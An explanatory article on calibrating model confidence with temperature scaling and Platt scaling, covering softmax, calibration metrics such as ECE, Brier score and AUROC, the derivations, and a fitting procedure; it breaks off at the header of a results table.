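# Temperature Scaling and Platt Scaling: How They Calibrate Model Confidence and Why They Miss Errors

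## What does a model's confidence score measure?

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling adjust the probabilities that a trained machine-learning model assigns to its answers so that they better match how often the model is right. Both apply a simple formula, with one or two adjustable numbers, to the model's raw scores. John Platt proposed his method in 1999 for support vector machines, an older family of classifiers. Temperature scaling became popular for neural networks after Guo, Pleiss and colleagues showed in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that the probabilities from accurate networks of the time poorly matched how often they were right, and that fitting one number corrected much of the mismatch.

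Confidence scores matter because people and machines act on them. Guo and colleagues give the example of automated diagnosis, where a doctor should take over a case when the network's confidence is low. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling adjust only the network's final scores, so they can change what a score of 0.9 means on average but add no information about any particular answer.

### From an input to a score

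A neural network processes an input in layers, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers called the hidden state. A language model reads and writes text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds one such list for each token position. Real models use thousands of numbers per position, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes a toy model that uses two. After three tokens of context, the toy model holds three pairs of numbers, and it computes the scores for the next token from only the last pair, 1.0 and 0.5.

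The final linear layer turns that last hidden state into scores. It multiplies the hidden state $h$ by a matrix $W$ and adds a list of offsets $b$:

$$z = Wh + b$$

Each row of $W$ belongs to one candidate, so the result $z$ holds one raw number per candidate. These raw numbers are the logits. They can be negative or larger than one, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

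*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives an example in which the text so far is "The dog chased" and the vocabulary has only three tokens: cat, ball and car. Their logits are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. The exponentials of these logits are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which add up to 11.22. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. The highest, 0.659 for "cat", is the maximum softmax probability, the most common confidence score. Adding 5 to all three logits would leave every probability unchanged, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

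An image classifier ends in the same way, with classes such as "cat" and "truck" in place of tokens. But a classifier does this once per input, while a language model appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation until it produces a token that marks the end. A thirty-token answer therefore comes with thirty probability distributions, and we still have to decide how to get one confidence score from them. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) applies softmax to only the logits of the four option letters and uses the largest probability as the score.

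The maximum softmax probability is the probability a model assigns to its predicted class, so obtaining it requires no extra computation. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) made it the standard baseline for detecting errors, testing how well it separated correctly classified test examples from misclassified ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel also warned that the probability is misleading as a measure of confidence when viewed on its own, and they reported its average on wrong predictions to show this. Softmax ensures that the outputs are positive and sum to one, but not that answers scored 0.659 are right 65.9% of the time.

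### Calibration

Whether they are is the question of calibration. A model is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ is correct. Out of 100 answers at 0.8, about 80 should be right. Guo and colleagues write the condition as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence score. The condition concerns a population of answers. It promises nothing about any single one, and it is separate from accuracy: a model that is right 55% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.55 satisfies it perfectly.

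That definition covers only the top answer. A stricter one covers the whole list of probabilities. It requires that among all inputs for which the model outputs a given list, each class $k$ is the true class in exactly a fraction $p_k$ of cases, where $p_k$ is its probability in the list. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three diseases, and among patients with that output the true shares are 60%, 20% and 20%. The top answer is calibrated but the full list isn't, and a doctor who relies on the 0.1 to rule out the third disease will miss it in 20% of these patients instead of the expected 10%. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) calls the strict version full calibration and the weaker one top-class calibration. A confidence score for a single answer needs only top-class calibration, which is all that most of the literature on language models measures.

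Confidence varies continuously, so two answers rarely have exactly the same score. Researchers therefore measure calibration by sorting answers into groups with similar scores. The invented test below has 200 answers in three groups.

| Group | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 0.50 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Middle | 60 | 0.75 | 39 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
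| High | 100 | 0.95 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

A reliability diagram plots these groups as points, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A perfectly calibrated model has every point on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence and points above it show underconfidence, so this model is slightly underconfident in its low group and increasingly overconfident in the higher ones. Guo and colleagues drew such diagrams for two image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. The points for LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, lay close to the diagonal. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. The diagram doesn't show how many answers each point represents, so a large gap may involve only a handful of cases.

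The expected calibration error (ECE) deals with that by weighting each gap by the size of its group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $M$ is the number of groups, $n_m$ the number of answers in group $m$, and $N$ the total. For the table:

$$0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.15 = 0.115$$

On average, confidence differs from accuracy by 11.5 percentage points. Comparing only the overall averages (confidence 0.80, accuracy 0.705) would give 9.5 points, because underconfidence in the low group would cancel part of the overconfidence elsewhere. Taking the absolute value of each group's gap prevents this cancelling between groups, but cancelling within a group stays hidden, which is one reason the result depends on the choice of groups.

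Calibration is not hard to compute. It requires a confidence score and a right-or-wrong verdict for each answer, and most benchmarks can supply both. Yet in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures. They offer the review as an illustration, not a complete survey.

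### The Brier score and log-loss

ECE has a weakness that the remaining measures help to expose: a model can reach zero without separating a single good answer from a bad one. The Brier score and log-loss are harder to satisfy. Both compare each score with the outcome of that same answer, with no grouping. Let $y_i$ be 1 if answer $i$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $p_i$ be its confidence score. Then

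$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

$$\text{Log-loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\bigr]$$

Lower is better for both the Brier score and log-loss. They differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. A wrong answer given with 0.5 confidence gets a penalty of 0.25 under the Brier score and 0.69 under log-loss. At 0.95 confidence, the penalties are 0.90 and 3.00. As confidence in a wrong answer approaches 1, the Brier penalty approaches 1, while the log-loss penalty grows without limit.

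Log-loss and the Brier score also have versions that use the whole list of class probabilities. Log-loss is then the average of $-\ln p$, where $p is the probability the model gave to the true class, and the Brier score sums the squared differences over all classes. With two classes, that sum is twice the value from the formula above, so Brier scores from different papers are not always comparable.

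The two measures are proper scoring rules, which means that nobody can improve the expected result by reporting something other than the true probability. The algebra is short for the Brier score. If an answer has a true chance $q$ of being correct and the model reports $p$, the expected cost is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term is zero when $p = q$. The remaining term, $q(1-q)$, is largest when the answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, and zero when it is certain to be right or certain to be wrong.

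The same split works for the groups in the table. If every answer carries exactly its group's average confidence, the Brier score is 0.2125. The gaps between confidence and accuracy account for $0.2 \times 0.05^2 + 0.3 \times 0.10^2 + 0.5 \times 0.15^2$, or about 0.015. The other 0.198 would remain even if the three scores matched the true accuracies of 0.55, 0.65 and 0.80, because each group mixes right and wrong answers under one score. Part of that mixing may be unavoidable chance. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) studies another part as grouping loss, the extra error from giving one score to answers whose true chances of being right differ.

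### Telling right answers from wrong ones

The ability to give correct answers higher scores than wrong ones is discrimination. Its usual measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The name comes from a plot of true against false alarms, but the number has a plainer meaning, which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains as a bet. Draw one correct and one wrong answer at random and bet that the correct one has the higher score. AUROC is the share of such bets one would win, with a tie counting as half a win:

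$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+ = s^-)$$

where $s^+$ is the score of the correct answer and $s^-$ that of the wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The model in the table, with 141 correct and 59 wrong answers, has an AUROC of about 0.63. Only the order of the scores enters the calculation. Halving every score, or squaring it, changes nothing.

Selective prediction depends on discrimination, because the system answers only when its confidence score passes a threshold and otherwise abstains or refers the case to a person. The share of questions it answers is its coverage, and the error rate on those questions is its selective risk. With a threshold of 0.9, the model in the table answers half the questions and gets 20% of them wrong. With a threshold of 0.7, it answers 80% and gets about 26% of them wrong. With no threshold, it answers every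 question and gets 29.5% wrong. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold.

The area under that curve (AURC) condenses it to one number. Sort the answers from most to least confident, let $R_k$ be the error rate among the top $k$, and average:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

A lower AURC is better, but the value also depends on the model's accuracy. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules, therefore places it between two reference points. A random order gives a risk equal to the overall error rate at every coverage. A perfect order puts all errors last and gives the lowest AURC possible at the model's accuracy. For a model with an error rate of 29.5%, these values are 0.295 and about 0.05, so an AURC of 0.25 would be poor. A model that gets 60% of questions wrong cannot reach an AURC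 of 0.2 even with a perfect order.

A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated and still fail to discriminate between correct and incorrect answers. If a model is right on 70% of questions and assigns 0.7 to every answer, its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 and its risk-coverage curve is flat. Any threshold accepts every answer or rejects every answer, so the score can't be used to find errors.

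Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) quantify this in *Calibration Is Not Enough* by simulating 100,000 questions with ten answers each. They assigned each question a random difficulty, which set the chance that each answer would be correct, and then compared four ways of assigning confidence.

| Confidence assigned to each answer | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if correct, 0 if wrong (an oracle) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
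| True chance of success on that question | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Average accuracy over all questions | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Random 0 or 1, drawn with the question's chance of success | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The overall average does as well as the oracle on ECE but worse on the Brier score, which improves as scores move closer to the outcomes of individual answers. The random zeros and ones have by far the worst calibration, yet they rank answers better than the perfectly calibrated average does, because a 1 is more likely to be assigned to an easy question.

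A model can also separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose it answers 60% of questions correctly, and gives a confidence of 0.95 to every correct answer and 0.85 to every wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.9 catches all errors. But the answers marked 0.85 are never right, and the ECE is 0.37. Expected losses calculated from these scores would be badly wrong.

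Researchers disagree about whether calibration or ranking matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less interpretable and less useful for deployment than calibration. Eusebi and colleagues use AURC as their main measure because the order of the scores determines which cases a system sets aside. The right priority depends on the use: sending the least confident tenth of cases to a reviewer requires only a good ranking, but weighing the harm of an error against the effort of a review requires calibrated probabilities.

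### Correcting scores after training

Platt scaling and temperature scaling are usually called post-hoc calibration methods. A more specific name is post-logit calibration, because the correction happens after the model computes its logits. The model stays frozen, and a function $g$ takes only its logits or probabilities and returns new probabilities. Engineers fit $g$ on a calibration set of labelled examples that were not used in training, then apply it to every later output. Berta and colleagues point out that this works for any model that outputs probabilities, even if the user can't access its internals. Because $g$ uses only the model's outputs, two inputs with identical logits must receive identical corrected scores, however different their hidden states were.

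Temperature scaling divides all logits by one positive number $T$ before the softmax. In the dog example, $T = 2$ turns the logits into 1.0, 0.5 and 0.05 and lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.66 to 0.50, while $T = 0.5$ raises it to 0.86. The order of the candidates never changes, so "cat" remains the top prediction.

Language models also have a "temperature" setting, which makes generated text more or less varied. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) explains that this setting uses the same formula as calibration but for a different purpose. In calibration, labelled examples determine $T$, which improves the confidence score without changing the answer. In sampling, a person sets $T$ without using labels, and the model draws its next token at random from the altered probabilities, so the setting changes the text itself. At a sampling temperature of zero, the model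 always takes the token with the largest logit, which makes its output repeatable but not necessarily correct.

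## How do Platt scaling and temperature scaling work?

John Platt designed Platt scaling, the older of the two methods, for classifiers that don't output probabilities, such as support vector machines (SVMs). An SVM separates two classes, positive and negative, with a boundary. It gives each input a score $s$, which is above zero on the positive side, below zero on the negative side, and farther from zero the farther the input is from the boundary. An input with a score of 1.7 is well on the positive side of the boundary, but the chance that it really is positive could be 80% or 99%.

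### Platt's sigmoid

Platt (1999), in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, wanted probabilities because a classifier's output is often only a small part of a larger decision. A speech recogniser, for example, has to combine results for individual sounds into a judgement about a whole word. Training a different kind of classifier on log-loss already gave probabilities, but it lost the sparseness of an SVM, whose score depends on only some of its training examples. Vladimir Vapnik, a co-inventor of SVMs, had proposed using an input's position along the boundary as well as its distance from it, but this required solving a system of equations for every new input. Platt left the SVM unchanged and used only the distance, so two inputs with the same score get the same probability even if they lie near different parts of the boundary.

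Platt took the shape of his correction from data. Within each class, the scores seemed to follow an exponential distribution more closely than a bell curve. Suppose the density of scores is proportional to $e^{\alpha s}$ among positives and to $e^{-\gamma s}$ among negatives. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input with score $s$ is positive are then a constant times $e^{(\alpha+\gamma)s}$, so the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line with the score. Solving for the probability gives an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid:

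$$P(\text{positive} \mid s) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(As + B)}$$

The slope $A$ is normally negative, so higher scores give higher probabilities, and the offset $B$ shifts the curve left or right. Other researchers had fitted a separate bell curve to each class, but with that method the probability of a positive can fall as the score rises beyond some point.

With $A = -1.5$ and $B = 0.3$, scores of −1, 0 and 1 become probabilities of 0.14, 0.43 and 0.77. The probability reaches 0.5 at a score of 0.2, while the SVM's boundary is at 0. The SVM therefore classifies an input with a score of 0.1 as positive, but its probability of being positive is only 0.46, so classifying it with a probability threshold of 0.5 would reverse the SVM's decision.

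To find $A$ and $B$, Platt minimised the log-loss of the sigmoid's outputs over labelled examples. He moved the outcomes, normally 1 for positives and 0 for negatives, slightly inward to get a target for each class. With $N_+$ positive and $N_-$ negative examples, he used

$$t_+ = \frac{N_+ + 1}{N_+ + 2}, \qquad t_- = \frac{1}{N_- + 2}$$

For 80 positives and 20 negatives, the targets are 81/82 (0.988) for positives and 1/22 (0.045) for negatives. The adjustment is larger for the negatives because 20 examples are weaker evidence than 80. Laplace's rule of succession gives the same numbers. It estimates the chance that an event happens next time as $(N+1)/(N+2)$ if the event has happened in all of $N$ trials and every probability seemed equally plausible beforehand.

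Smoothing matters most when some threshold on the score perfectly separates the positive and negative examples. With targets of 1 and 0, a steeper curve would always lower the loss, so the best slope would be infinite. Every new input not exactly on the threshold would get a probability of 0 or 1. With a smoothed target of 0.988, raising a positive example's probability from 0.988 to 0.999 increases the loss, so the best slope stays finite.

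The scores also have to come from examples outside the SVM's training data, because training leaves some examples with scores of exactly +1 or −1, the edges of the margin between the classes. Scores for new inputs don't cluster at those values. Holding back 30% of the data to fit the sigmoid can solve this. Three-fold cross-validation wastes less data. It trains an SVM on two thirds of the data, scores the remaining third, and rotates until every example has a score from an SVM that did not train on it.

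For neural networks, Guo and colleagues write the formula as $\sigma(az+b)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, $z$ is the logit of the positive class, $a = -A$ and $b = -B$. The same curve can correct a confidence score directly, in which case "positive" means "this answer is correct" and $s$ can be any number that tends to be higher for correct answers.

Platt scaling behaves differently depending on whether its input is a logit or a probability. Scikit-learn applies Platt's sigmoid to predicted probabilities. Berta and colleagues tested both this version and the one that uses logits, which they consider more natural. With logits, $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ leave an already calibrated model unchanged. No values of $a$ and $b$ do this with probabilities, because limiting the input to between 0 and 1 also limits the range of the output. If $a = 4$ and $b = -2$, for instance, the output stays between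 0.12 and 0.88.

Platt's formula was sound, but his published pseudo-code could fail to find the best $A$ and $B$. Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines* (2007), found that a bug in the loop that computed the loss made it use the last example's target for every example, and that the rule for choosing steps did not guarantee convergence. Rounding was also a problem, because when $p$ is very close to 1, calculating $1-p$ subtracts two nearly equal numbers and can return exactly zero. For example, at $s = 1$, $A = -64$ and $B = 0$, the computer returns zero although the true value of $1-p$ is about $1.6 \times 10^{-28}$. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which Platt's code replaced with −200.

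Lin and colleagues proved that the loss is convex in $A$ and $B$, so any minimum is global. They rearranged the formulas to avoid the subtraction and switched to Newton's method, which uses the slope and curvature of the loss to choose each step. If a step doesn't reduce the loss enough, their version halves it. They compared it with Platt's code, after fixing the bug, on 110 fitting problems from each of two datasets. On the first dataset, both reached the same average loss. On the second, Platt's code averaged 589 overflow errors and had a slightly higher final loss, 158.62 against 157.83. LIBSVM, a widely used SVM library, has included the corrected algorithm since version 2.6.

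### Dividing the logits by a temperature

For networks with many classes, Guo and colleagues simplified Platt's approach to one number that divides every logit:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}, \qquad T > 0$$

For three classes with logits 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities at four temperatures are:

| Temperature | First class | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
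| 1 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

A temperature of 1 changes nothing. Higher temperatures move all three probabilities towards one third, and lower ones move the first towards 1.

Temperature scaling raises the ratio between any two class probabilities to the power $1/T$. At $T = 1$ the first class is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as the second. At $T = 2$ it is $e^1$, or about 2.7, times as probable, which is the square root of the original ratio. An engineer who has the probabilities but not the logits can therefore raise each probability to the power $1/T$ and divide each result by their sum, and Mattei and Loureiro confirm that the result is identical. Rounding can make this inaccurate for extremely confident predictions, which a computer may store as exactly 1 and 0. But Berta and colleagues found that, on image classifiers, working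 from log-probabilities was never significantly worse than working from logits.

With two classes, the formula reduces to

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\bigl(-(z_1 - z_2)/T\bigr)}$$

With two classes, temperature scaling is Platt's sigmoid with $s = z_1 - z_2$, $A = -1/T$ and $B = 0$, so it is Platt scaling without the offset $B$. Equal logits give 0.5 at every temperature, so if a disease detector consistently assigns too much probability to "ill", fitting $B$ can correct the bias but fitting $T$ can't.

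Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of temperature for calibration, but Mattei and Loureiro trace it to a 1958 paper by the statistician David Cox. Cox tested two-class probabilities by estimating the multiplier $1/T$ from data. An estimate of 1 is consistent with calibration, a lower one means the probabilities vary too much, and a higher one means they vary too little. Medical researchers still use versions of his test.

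### How log-loss determines the temperature

The derivation is easier with $\beta = 1/T$, so that the method multiplies the logits by $\beta$. For an example whose true class is $y$, the log-loss is $\ln \sum_k e^{\beta z_k} - \beta z_y$. Averaging over the $n$ examples in the calibration set and differentiating gives

$$\frac{dL}{d\beta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(\sum_k p_{ik} z_{ik} - z_{i y_i}\Bigr)$$

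The inner sum is the expected logit for example $i$, an average of its logits weighted by the scaled probabilities. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} z_{i y_i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_k p_{ik} z_{ik}$$

At the fitted temperature, the mean logit of the true class equals the mean logit expected under the scaled probabilities. An overconfident model puts more probability on the highest logits than the labels justify, so its expected logit is too large at $T = 1$. Fitting therefore lowers $\beta = 1/T$, which raises $T$.

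The second derivative of the loss with respect to $\beta$ is the variance of the logits under the scaled probabilities, averaged over the examples. A variance is never negative, so the loss is convex in $\beta$, and a downhill search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. The loss is not generally convex in $T$, because it flattens out as $T$ grows, but its minimum is at $T = 1/\beta$ for the same optimal $\beta$.

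Mattei and Loureiro show that one misclassified example in the calibration set is enough to make the minimum unique. (For $T$ to be finite, the true class must also have above-average logits overall, which holds for any useful classifier.) If every calibration example is classified correctly, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, so the best temperature is zero. This can happen by chance with a small calibration set, and the fitted temperature then makes an overconfident model certain of every prediction. Mattei and Loureiro suggest requiring $T$ to be at least 1, or smoothing the fit slightly, much as Platt smoothed his targets.

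A simple case can be solved by hand. Suppose a two-class model gives every answer a logit gap of 3, which means a confidence of 0.95, and 80% of the answers are right. Set the logit of the chosen class to 3 and the other to 0. The true class then has a mean logit of $0.8 \times 3 = 2.4$. The expected logit is $3\sigma(3/T)$. These are equal when $\sigma(3/T) = 0.8$, so

$$\frac{3}{T} = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4, \qquad T = \frac{3}{\ln 4} \approx 2.16$$

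Every answer now has a confidence of 0.80, and the average log-loss falls from 0.65 to 0.50.

The condition can also be read in terms of entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. In the same example, the original 0.95/0.05 split has an entropy of 0.19, which would be the average loss if those probabilities were right. The actual loss was 0.65. After scaling, the entropy and the actual loss are both 0.50. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the fit always makes these two quantities equal, and Guo and colleagues observed the match on CIFAR-100 when they fitted $T$ at successive points in a network's training. The best temperature rose as training went on, because the network's probabilities became steadily more concentrated.

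One temperature usually cannot fix two different errors. A second group of answers, as large as the first, might have a logit gap of 1 and so a confidence of 0.73. If 73% of them are right, they need no correction. Minimizing log-loss over both groups gives $T \approx 1.87$. The first group's confidence drops to 0.83, still above its accuracy of 0.80, while the second group's drops to 0.63, ten points below its accuracy. The expected calibration error falls only from 0.077 to 0.066. Platt's two-number curve, fitted without smoothing to whether each answer is correct, would match both groups exactly, with $a \approx 0.20$ and $b \approx 0.80$, but it might not match all the groups if there were a third.

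The fitted temperature also depends on the choice of log-loss as the criterion. Mattei and Loureiro describe an alternative called expectation consistency, which picks the temperature at which average confidence equals accuracy. In the two-group example, that temperature is about 1.55, compared with 1.87 under log-loss. The results differ because no single temperature suits both groups, and the two criteria balance the groups differently.

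Guo and colleagues offer an explanation for why minimising log-loss again improves calibration, even though the network was usually trained on log-loss already. Once a network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident, but the extra confidence isn't justified on new data. In one of their CIFAR-100 runs, test error fell from 29% to 27% while log-loss on the test images got worse. Temperature scaling fits a single number on fresh examples, so it has little room to overfit. Mattei and Loureiro caution that overfitting may not be the full explanation, since theoretical studies of simpler models find that adding parameters can either worsen or improve calibration.

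### Why division?

An engineer could reduce overconfidence in other ways, such as mixing each list of probabilities with a uniform one. Three mathematical results distinguish temperature scaling from these alternatives.

Guo and colleagues derive it from the principle of maximum entropy. Suppose we may assign any probabilities $q_{ik}$ to the classes of each calibration example, as long as they sum to one for each example and satisfy the matching condition above: the total logit of the true classes must equal the total expected logit. Many assignments qualify. The principle selects the one with the largest total entropy, which adds no confidence beyond what the condition requires. Introduce a multiplier $\lambda$ for the matching condition and a multiplier $\mu_i$ for each example's sum, and set the derivative with respect to $q_{ik}$ to zero:

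$$-\ln q_{ik} - 1 + \lambda z_{ik} + \mu_i = 0$$

So $q_{ik}$ is proportional to $e^{\lambda z_{ik}}$, and dividing by the sum over classes gives a softmax with $T = 1/\lambda$. This explains the form of temperature scaling, but it doesn't show that the true probabilities have that form. The matching condition constrains one average over the entire calibration set, and in the two-group example it held even though both groups were miscalibrated.

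Suppose we want to bring the entropy of one input's probabilities to a chosen level while changing them as little as possible. Mattei and Loureiro measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_k q_k \ln(q_k/p_k)$, where $p$ is the original list and $q$ the new one. If every class has a nonzero probability and one class is the clear favourite, the closest list with the required entropy is always a temperature-scaled version of the original. In their example, the probabilities 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90 have an entropy of about 0.36, and the target is 0.9. The solution is $\beta \approx 0.37$, or $T \approx 2.7$, which gives roughly 0.12, 0.26 and 0.62. With a different measure of distance, temperature scaling would generally not give the closest list.

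Raising the temperature increases the entropy and lowers the top probability of every prediction whose logits are not all equal. Mattei and Loureiro point out that although each prediction becomes more even across classes, the average prediction over many inputs need not.

A theorem published in 2026 applies to any correction that multiplies the list of logits by a matrix $W$ and adds a list of offsets $b$. If the correction never changes which class has the highest probability, whatever the logits, then it is equivalent to temperature scaling.

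A linear correction to the logits that never changes the predicted class must be equivalent to temperature scaling. If two classes $j$ and $k$ share the top logit, they must still be tied after the correction. The corrected difference between them is a linear function that is zero whenever $z_j = z_k$, so it must equal $c_{jk}(z_j - z_k)$ for some constant $c_{jk}$, which must be positive to keep the classes in order. For any third class $l$, the corrected difference between $j$ and $l$ is the sum of the corrected differences between $j$ and $k$ and between $k$ and $l$. This can hold for all logits only if the three constants are equal, so every difference is multiplied by the same number, $1/T$. The correction may also add the same amount to all the logits, but this doesn't change the softmax output.

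The theorem covers only corrections that preserve the model's choice for every possible list of logits, so a fitted matrix could still leave every choice in a particular test set unchanged. The theorem also doesn't rule out nonlinear corrections that are more flexible than a single temperature and still never change the model's choice.

### Corrections with more freedom

Vector scaling and matrix scaling, both from Guo and colleagues, extend Platt's formula to many classes. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset. It can raise the probability of a class when the network's estimates for that class are systematically too low, which temperature scaling cannot do. Matrix scaling computes $Wz + b$ with a full matrix $W$, so the corrected logit for "truck" can also depend on the logit for "car". With two classes, matrix scaling reduces to Platt scaling.

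The extra freedom requires more parameters. For $K$ classes, vector scaling fits $2K$ parameters and matrix scaling fits $K^2 + K$, which is just over a million for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image dataset. Berta and colleagues list several later variants that penalise large or unnecessary adjustments to avoid fitting noise. One of them, Dirichlet calibration, applies the matrix to log-probabilities instead of logits.

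*Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (Tomani, Cremers and Buettner, 2021) describes a method that still divides the logits by a temperature but lets the temperature vary between inputs. A small neural network takes the ten highest logits, sorted from largest to smallest, and outputs a temperature for that input. Because the logits are sorted, the temperature depends on their values and not on which classes they belong to. The network has two hidden layers of five units each, with about 90 parameters in total. Instead of minimising log-loss, Tomani and colleagues fitted the network by minimising the squared difference between the scaled probabilities and the true labels, summed over classes.

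The method still divides all of an input's logits by one positive number, so the predicted class stays the same. The theorem does not apply because this number depends on the logits, which makes the correction nonlinear. The method can assign different temperatures to two predictions with the same top probability if one other class scores close to the top in the first and nine other classes all score far below it in the second. Two inputs with identical logits still receive the same temperature.

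Ensemble temperature scaling, a simpler method that Tomani and colleagues used as a comparison, takes a weighted average of three lists of probabilities: one at a fitted temperature, the original list, and a uniform list.

Isotonic regression replaces each confidence score using a step function that never decreases as the score rises, rather than a fixed formula. It chooses the steps that minimise squared error on the calibration set. Suppose five answers have scores of 0.55, 0.62, 0.70, 0.81 and 0.93, and the second, fourth and fifth are correct, so the outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second outcome is higher than the third, so the method merges them into one step at their average. The fitted values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

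A staircase can fit almost any pattern of miscalibration as long as accuracy rises with the score. But a step based on few examples is unreliable, as the values of exactly 0 and 1 show, and all answers on one step get the same score. Histogram binning is a similar but cruder method that fixes the groups in advance and gives each answer the observed accuracy of its group.

With more than two classes, the usual approach is to fit a separate step function for each class against all the others, then rescale the results to sum to one. Because each class has its own function, this can change which class has the highest probability.

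| Method | Correction | Numbers to fit with 100 classes | Can the chosen class change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | $z/T$ | 1 | No |
| Vector scaling | A multiplier and an offset for each class | 200 | Yes |
| Matrix scaling | $Wz + b$ | 10,100 | Yes |
| Per-input temperature | $z/T(z)$ | About 90 | No |
| Isotonic regression | One staircase per class | Depends on the data | Yes |

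More parameters do not reliably mean better calibration. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, matrix scaling often did worse than a single temperature.

### Fitting, step by step

1. Freeze the model and set aside a calibration set that resembles the inputs it will meet in use. Keep a separate test set as well.
2. Run the model once on each calibration example and store the logits and the true label. The fit needs nothing else from the model, so it can run on an ordinary computer in a fraction of a second.
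3. Decide what the correction should predict. Temperature scaling uses the true class of each example. Platt scaling uses a yes-or-no label, which can be the class in a two-class problem or whether the model's answer was correct.
4. For Platt scaling, count the positives and negatives and replace the labels with the smoothed targets.
5. Minimise the log-loss. For Platt scaling, use the corrected algorithm of Lin and colleagues. For temperature scaling, almost any method works. Bisection starts with a range of $\beta$ and repeatedly halves it. In the two-group example, the derivative is positive at $\beta = 1$, so $\beta$ is too high, and negative at 0.5, so it is too low. At 0.75 and then at 0.625 it is positive again. The range keeps shrinking around 0.536, which corresponds to $T \approx 1.87$.
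6. Check the fitted values. A temperature close to zero usually means that the calibration set contains no errors, and the remedy is more data or a lower limit on $T$. In Platt scaling, a slope with the wrong sign means that higher scores went with fewer positives.
7. Compare log-loss and calibration on the test set before and after the correction. The calibration set is unsuitable for this, because the fit has already adapted to it.
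8. Store the fitted numbers and apply them to every new output. For temperature scaling, this means adding one multiplication by $1/T$ between the logits and the softmax.

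## How much calibration error do they remove?

Temperature scaling usually removes most of the measured calibration error in an overconfident image classifier, but it often removes almost none in models that predict from tabular data, such as rows of patient records. The measure also matters, because a correction can score well on ECE even when it makes the probabilities less useful.

### The 2017 experiments

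Guo and colleagues tested six image datasets and four document tasks. The image datasets ranged from CIFAR-10, with ten classes, to ImageNet, with 1,000. The document tasks were to sort news articles by topic and to judge the sentiment of film reviews. For each trained network they fitted several corrections on held-out examples (5,000 images for CIFAR-100 and 25,000 for ImageNet) and computed ECE on test data, using 15 groups of equal width. Five of their 19 combinations of network and dataset show the range of results, with ECE in per cent:

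| Network and dataset | Before | Temperature | Vector | Matrix | Histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
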